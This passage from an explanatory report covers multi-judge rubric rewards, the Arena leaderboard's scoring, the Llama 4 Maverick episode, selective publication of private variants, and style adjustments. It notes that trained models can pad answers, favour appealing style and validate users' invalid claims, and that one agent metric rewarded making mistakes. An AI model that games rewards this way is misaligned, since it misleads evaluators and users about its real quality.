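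The method also drops an answer from the update when the judges disagree strongly, which for HealthBench meant a gap of more than 1.2 points. It replaces the dropped answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, which makes the dropped answer's advantage zero.

| Judges | How their ratings were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | – | 33.9% |
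| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disagreements dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 36.4% |

Neither plain averaging nor confidence weighting alone beat the best single judge. Dropping disagreements helped both pairs, and combining this with confidence weighting gave the best result. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but a model from another family ranked the combined method first too. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the combined method scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

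The HealthBench results also depended heavily on the cut-off. In a test with Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 prompts, the score was 31.4% when the method dropped no answers, 27.3% when it dropped the most disputed 2%, and 33.0% when it dropped the most disputed 5%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% should lower the score when dropping 5% raises it. Differences between training runs may explain part of this, and the reported margins of error for HealthBench don't include them. Dropping disputed answers can also discard a case in which one judge correctly notices a danger that the other misses.

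Combining judges doesn't supply a missing criterion, because they all use the same rubric. Liu and colleagues tested a length penalty during training to reduce padding. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts from 29.6% to 31.4%. The test favoured shorter answers by cutting them off at about 1,000 tokens, but the penalty at least shortened answers without lowering the score.

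Other methods change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the list varies between steps. This makes it harder for the policy to tailor answers to one list, but it doesn't add criteria missing from the original rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair faults in the rubrics before training begins.

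## Public votes and the Arena leaderboard

On Arena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Voters can prefer an answer for any reason, whereas an AI judge with a rubric checks each answer for listed qualities. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. At that time it reported more than five million monthly users.

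The votes rank whole models, and no training program uses the score directly. It affects training through developers, who use it to choose between versions of a model and can train on the prompts that visitors write. Developers have a strong incentive to rank highly. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment based on these scores.

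### From votes to one score per model

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Its points follow the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and a lead of 15 points about 52%. The fit accounts for the strength of each opponent, so a model gains little from beating weak ones. It can also compare two models that were never paired in a vote, as long as shared opponents connect them.

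Every score contains random error, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If a model meets equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, and there are no ties, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) after n votes is about 347/√n points. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released.

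LMArena's operators said in a statement, which Willison (2025) also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles (the site's term for comparisons) and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder (2025) found that version in 32nd place on 12 April, though it noted that the score differences between models were often marginal.

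According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it was experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one experimental. The episode shows that two versions of a model can rank very differently with voters. Neither side explained in its statement what Meta had changed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from better answers and how much from a more appealing style.

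### Private tests and selective publication

Meta had tested many versions on the site before the launch. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google, though these counts are approximate because models can misidentify themselves. The wider study used two million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

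In a private test, only the developer learns each variant's score, so it can release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues argue that this favoured a few large companies that knew about the option.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the system could handle, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The rules published by LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, do describe anonymous tests and allow developers to withdraw a model. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

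### How choosing the best inflates a score

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. Some will score too high by luck and others too low. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring variant will appear about 15 points better than it is. The overstatement is about 6 points with two variants, 20 with 27, and 22 with 50.

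Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. The table shows the average result of choosing the best of ten variants when their true scores vary too.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |

New votes reduce the part of a model's rating gain from private testing that came from luck, but not the part that is real. If the site pools 1,200 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, an overstatement of 15 points falls to about 6.

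Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with variants whose true scores differed. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. By the same arithmetic, these gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed. It also argues that helping developers find a variant that really is better is part of a benchmark's job.

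When the operators simulated 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, the best score was only about 11 points too high, close to the 14 points given by the formula above. However, their current rules allow a score after 1,000 votes, at which point the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 25 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. The operators replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They are right, but a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance alone.

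### Unequal access to battles and data

A developer who serves a model through its own API receives every prompt the site sends to that model. At the time of the study, developers whose models ran on other companies' servers could request only 20% of the data on their models. Private variants bring in more prompts. For example, Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The operators objected to an open-source figure of 8.8% because it left out open-weight models, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models to count as open.

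Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3%. The operators said they showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve the experience for users.

The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain. In a simulation with four models, where the mix of prompts shifted from one kind of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The retired model's record came mostly from the old tasks, but the fit treated it as equally informative about the new ones.

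### Training on Arena data

Access to past prompts is useful because some are submitted again. About 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times to estimate the benefit of training on such data. The runs had the same length and settings, and differed only in the share of training data from Arena battles. The rest of the data came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

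They tested the models on Arena Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. If people had voted the same way, the gain would be about 200 Arena points against that opponent. But the operators pointed out that no people voted in this test. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. A correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that the test will still predict votes once developers train for the kind of prompt it uses.

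The experiment shows that Arena data can bring a large gain on Arena-like prompts without improving scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model writes or explains, so the gain might reflect better answers as well as answers that match the judge's preferences.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

A variant that keeps its lead after thousands of new votes is really better at winning votes. Its answers may be more accurate or more useful, or they may just look more thorough. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment that tries to separate style from content. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry fit: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With s for a model's score, z for a difference in one feature and γ for that feature's effect on votes,

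P(A beats B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + Σ γ z )

Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, then rescaled so that the features are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates the scores and the effects together, so if longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, that advantage appears in γ rather than in the scores.

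Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each formatting feature. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, an answer longer by that amount has 1.28 times the odds of winning, equivalent to a rating lead of about 43 points. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

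The adjustment can't show that length itself caused the votes. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists. The coefficient for length may likewise reflect something the fit doesn't measure, such as careful step-by-step reasoning. In that case the adjustment removes credit a model deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials.

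The adjustment also cannot remove the effect of a feature that isn't in the fit. In a later analysis, Arena added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which another model classified. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones. With these features added, Claude 3.7 rose in rank and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, so style probably accounts for part of the experimental version's score. The features did not include agreement with the user, although Arena votes favour answers that validate users even when their moral or interpersonal claims are invalid.

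The adjustment also changes only the published scores. The votes still favour longer answers, and a developer who trains on them without a similar correction will teach the model that preference.

### What had changed by late 2026

The table compares the paper's five main recommendations with the rules in late October 2026, as set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
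|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant and forbid withdrawal | Scores of unreleased variants stay private, and developers can withdraw them |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
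| List every retired model | A public list records them |

Selective publication therefore remains possible, but its effect is easier to see. Since September 2025, the leaderboard has marked scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release. The operators had originally promised to do this only when more than ten models were in testing at once, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The rule they adopted covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify a threshold. Arena also shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position.

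Arena's rules now prohibit a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. Only models available to the public can stay on the leaderboard. Developers who want a score at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will publish, and Arena removes it from the leaderboard if the two differ. The April 2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers choose a system prompt for testing a public model. The October version no longer mentions this.

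Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes to the calculation. In July 2025 the operators improved the existing weighting, which gives less influence to battles between models that appear often, and strengthened the filter that limits how many times the most common prompts count. Weighting reduces the effect of uneven sampling, but a retired model still has no votes on current prompts. In May 2026 the operators began correcting for two biases in battles that start within an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

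Arena has also begun to rank models in other ways. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a service that started in July 2026 uses reward models based on millions of users' preferences. It may therefore reproduce the voters' biases. Another leaderboard, Agent Arena, uses signs of success and failure in longer tasks. Its score for responding to corrections originally counted only whether a model fixed mistakes that the user pointed out. A model therefore had to make mistakes to earn any credit, and making more gave it more chances. In September 2026 the operators changed the score to include turns that needed no correction.
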